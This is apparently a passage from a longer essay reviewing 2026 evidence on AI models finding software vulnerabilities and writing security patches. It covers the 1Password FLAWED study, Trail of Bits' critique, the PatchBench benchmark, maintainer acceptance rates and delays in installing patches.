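Adams's remark in 2023 that a model "can find some vulnerabilities" is now badly out of date. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The models' reports have also become more trustworthy. In a May 2026 update on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source code, all of which the model had rated high or critical. The reviewers found that 90.6% were real, although only 62.4% deserved that rating.

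Events have also largely answered her question of August 2024. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a post from April 2026, models can now develop a bare crash into a full chain of exploits, which is far more than a well-constrained subproblem. Her forecast that a full understanding would take years still looks right. The halting problem is a permanent limit, but it has done little to hinder useful tools.

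Adams's advice to combine AI with older computer science has held up best, but the reason for it has changed. In 2023 the models needed help to find flaws, whereas by October 2026 they were finding more candidates than people could check. Anthropic had collected more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months of scanning and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Adams had described the same shortage of attention among developers when she was planning INGOTS. When a flaw causes a crash, a proof of vulnerability can settle many of these cases automatically, but someone who knows what the software is supposed to do usually has to check a suspected logic bug.

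## Whether AI-written patches are correct and reach users

Repairing confirmed flaws and getting the repairs installed both went less smoothly in 2026 than the search for flaws did.

### The 1Password study

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested two leading models on six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including flaws in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Their employer, the password-manager company 1Password, published the study in August 2026. The six flaws had become public between late March and mid-May, so the official fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The researchers also chose flaws that were difficult to fix, and every official fix had to change several files, functions or paths through the code. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith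 Hoodlet*, that they wanted flaws that defenders would be rushing to fix and so might hand to a model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per flaw, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three sets of working conditions. Some prompts deliberately gave wrong information, as a mistaken colleague might. Under one set of conditions, the model could not build or run the code. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080 patches. The two models then graded these, and 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the averages:

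- 26.0% removed the flaw and left the rest of the software's behaviour alone.
- 20.1% removed the flaw but changed something else, for instance by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

More than a third of the patches that did remove the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, text from a user could reach a component that ran it as code. Both models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the text, but some other input may get past that filter. A sound fix replaces the component with a restricted one.

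### Trail of Bits' objections

In September, Trail of Bits (2026) replied with the post *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Two of the nine prompts, which produced 22% of the data, included an instruction to apply the wrong fix. The ban on testing affected 36% of the data, and both models ran at their default reasoning settings rather than the highest. Trail of Bits then looked only at trials in which the model could run code and was not told to apply the wrong fix. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied.

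The 86% and the 26% measure different things. An exploit is one route to a flaw, so a patch that blocks it may leave other routes open. To count as a clean fix in the study, a patch had to close every known route and leave the software's proper behaviour unchanged. Trail of Bits acknowledged that blocking the exploit doesn't prove that a repair is complete, but it gave no clean-fix rate for the same 3,067 patches, which would have shown how much the poor conditions mattered.

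Judging by the study's own figures, the bad advice seems to have mattered only a little. The clean-fix rate was 15% with wrong guidance and 31% with carefully checked, correct guidance. If the 15% figure is for the 22% of trials that Trail of Bits singled out, the rate in the other 78% would be (26 − 0.22 × 15) / 0.78, or about 29%. The effect of the ban on testing is harder to estimate. 1Password has since passed on feedback that its constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce".

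The choice of flaws is a more serious problem. Clean-fix rates ranged from 3% for one flaw to 60% for another, and Trail of Bits put the standard error of the average at about nine percentage points. Two standard errors either side of the 26% average gives a range of roughly 8% to 44%. Even that range assumes the six flaws were a random sample of complex flaws, which they were not.

The grading was also unreliable. When models graded their own patches, they matched human reviewers on the exact outcome in only 65.9% of the cases that people checked. Some graders marked a patch down for a change in behaviour that a correct fix requires, while others missed real defects. The official Linux fix contained an off-by-one error that 248 of the generated patches repeated, and the automatic grader caught it in only 24 of them. The study is good evidence that models in mid-2026 often failed at complex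 repairs, but 53.9% is not a sound estimate of the failure rate for ordinary ones.

Neither Trail of Bits nor 1Password is neutral. Trail of Bits and OpenAI jointly run Patch the Planet, a programme for repairing open-source software whose patches the study criticised. 1Password sells security software and used the study to launch its research team. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, noted that all the study's authors had come from Trail of Bits, as Hussain had. Hussain also criticised the study's scholarship, including its claim that there was "very little prior work". 1Password released all the patches and its tools, so outsiders can check both sides' claims.

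The study also lacks a human baseline, as flyingpenguin objected in *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*. Trail of Bits supplied one from its consulting work, where 283 (12.5%) of the 2,265 first fixes that developers submitted for flaws in their own software did not fully work. Those developers had detailed reports and a mix of easy and hard flaws, so the figure isn't comparable with 1Password's. A case from the web server freenginx is closer to a fair comparison, because an AI agent and the project's maintainer separately fixed the same memory flaw. Both fixes introduced the same new crash, and the agent's also left open one vulnerable path that the maintainer's closed.

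### Patches that only stop the crash

Two academic studies from the autumn avoid some of these problems by grading patches with tests rather than models. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. Developers often add a test when they fix a bug, and the researchers ran the models' patches against those tests. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%.

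One of their examples comes from the programming language PHP, whose range() function makes a list of values. The function crashed on certain mixtures of input types, and the developers corrected the faulty check. A more defensive patch that refused such mixtures would also prevent the crash, but it would reject range(9.9, '0'), a call that PHP is meant to accept. Both patches pass PHP's older tests, and the defensive one fails only the developers' new test.

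A patch can fail such a test and still be secure, so 60.7% isn't the share of patches that are secure. It is closer to a measure of what a maintainer would want, which AIxCC never scored beyond its abandoned bonus for style. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the crash but breaks a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That is too strong when attackers already have the exploit, since blocking it at least delays them. But a project that closes the bug report after such a patch may never look at the flaw again.

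Over three generations of Claude, the share of bugs on which the model passed the developers' tests rose from 43.8% to 60.7%. This was a bigger gain in percentage points than for stopping crashes, but failures on the developers' tests fell by 30%, compared with 56% for failures to stop the crash.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built *PatchBench*, a harder benchmark of 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They had found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' patches, probably because the models had memorized them. They therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code. They also kept only flaws whose cause was outside the functions named in the crash report.

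A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows why the distance between a crash and its cause matters. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a single list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have. The developers corrected the number, while an AI agent added a check at the point of the crash. With the agent's patch, similar calls could still cause the bad read, and some programs would produce wrong answers instead of crashing.

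The best agent in Shen and colleagues' main test, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks. In 81.7%, its patches also stopped related inputs from crashing the program, and in 59.2% they did all this while preserving the program's normal behaviour. On 67 tasks, all 11 agents failed, and raising the spending limit fivefold barely helped.

| Patches | Stopped the supplied crash or exploit | Passed the stricter check |
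|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, best agent, 213 flaws | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Le and colleagues, newest model, 112 bugs | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| 1Password, both models, six complex flaws | 86% (selected trials) | 26.0% (all trials) |

The 11 agents included the top three systems from AIxCC, running newer models. Team Atlanta's system solved 48.4%, Trail of Bits' Buttercup 42.7% and Theori's system 29.6%. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, solved 58.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that Buttercup and Theori's system used. The software that teams built around the models in 2025 therefore seems to have lost its advantage in writing patches, although these systems were being tested outside the contest they were designed for.

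The contest's own patch rates may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues inspected patches in their study of the final, and according to Shen and colleagues, they found that 16% to 38% of those from Team Atlanta's system and from Claude Code were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Some of the 43 flaws that DARPA counted as patched may therefore have survived. In that study, Claude Code with a 2025 model correctly repaired 33 of the contest's 63 flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer agents and reported steady progress.

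### What maintainers accepted

Maintainers' decisions are a more practical test. By 14 September 2026 they had dealt with 186 Patch the Planet submissions and merged 126, or 67.7%, according to Trail of Bits. They merged 91 of the 186, just under half, without any revision that affected security. They closed the other 60 submissions, mostly because someone had fixed the problem another way, and explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds. Trail of Bits also searched later changes to the same projects and found at least 15 bugs that its patches had caused, none of them an exploitable vulnerability.

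These results are much better than one would expect from the benchmarks, but engineers at a specialist security company directed the agents and checked their work before any maintainer saw it. This arrangement is closer to the "computer-human pipeline" that Adams wanted for INGOTS than to the autonomous systems of AIxCC. The results are encouraging for that approach, but most volunteer projects have no access to such engineers.

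### The gap between finding and fixing

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also uses the model to search open-source code. As of 22 May, it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them (6.1%), according to company figures reproduced by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a security mailing list.

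Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* called it "weird" that the projects had patched almost none of the flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not release details. The low share is partly due to the delay between reports and fixes. If a company reports ten flaws a day and maintainers fix each one exactly 50 days later, then after 60 days it has reported 600 flaws and they have fixed 100, or 17%, without neglecting any. The share is even lower if the company's reporting speeds up. On 22 May Glasswing was less than two months old, while the usual convention, which Anthropic follows, allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes that projects released without an announcement.

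The share was higher for serious flaws. In an update quoted by longform.social, Anthropic reported that 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws it had disclosed were patched, or 14%. If those 530 are among the 1,596, maintainers had fixed only 22 of the remaining 1,066, about 2%, which suggests that they were fixing the dangerous ones first. The May totals don't show how long patches take or what maintainers have fixed since. To measure the delay, Anthropic would have to follow the flaws it disclosed in a given week and count how many had patches 90 days later.

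Recent disclosure doesn't explain all of the delay. In the same update, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers were "severely capacity constrained" and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic also caused some of the delay. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 18 cases in which a project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

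### The work left for maintainers

After reviewing a proposed fix, a maintainer has to package the patch for every supported version and test its effects on each before releasing it (DSHR's Blog, 2026).

Checking a patch can take nearly as much thought as writing one. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an OpenSSF guide for developers, Wheeler (2026) quotes the 1Password researchers' argument that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. If so, a doubtful patch for such a flaw saves the maintainer little work. Wheeler adds that many flaws need only a small, local change, which AI can be especially good at making.

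cURL, which a great many programs use to transfer data, is an example of how the load on maintainers has changed. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, used to complain about worthless AI-generated reports. By 2026 most reports were valid. This is better for security, but it doesn't necessarily mean less work for the maintainers, because they have to write, test and release a fix for a valid report instead of just rejecting it.

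Companies that send reports can do some of this work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 64 proposed code changes and 51 written reports from the programme's first week. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the repaired software.

### From release to installation

A published patch protects only the people who install it. ARPA-H, the US health department's research agency and a partner in AIxCC, has put the average time to patch a vulnerability in health care at 491 days. Hospitals cannot freely restart a machine that is treating a patient, and they often depend on the manufacturer to approve or supply the update.

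Attackers now use AI to study published patches, which leaves defenders less time to install them. This removes much of the benefit of installing patches reasonably promptly. Suppose attackers need ten days to produce a working attack after a patch comes out. A company that installs the patch after 14 days is exposed for four. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days, more than three times as long. A hospital that takes 491 days was already far too slow, so its exposure barely changes, from 481 days to 490.

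Defenders can use the same technology to work faster. Trail of Bits reports that OpenAI's Codex has cut the time needed to backport a fix, or adapt it to older versions of a program, from days to hours. Backported fixes help organisations that cannot move to the newest version, since they can install a small repair instead. Models can also help test an update against each supported version before release, which might persuade cautious operators to install it sooner. But if a hospital has to wait for a maintenance window or a manufacturer's approval, producing the patch faster mostly lengthens the wait before it is installed.

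Adams's 2023 argument covers writing patches, and her remarks on software development and INGOTS allow for a maintainer's review. She does not explain in her published case how patches would reach the machines that need them, although her goal of automatically defending any software, including medical devices, depends on it.
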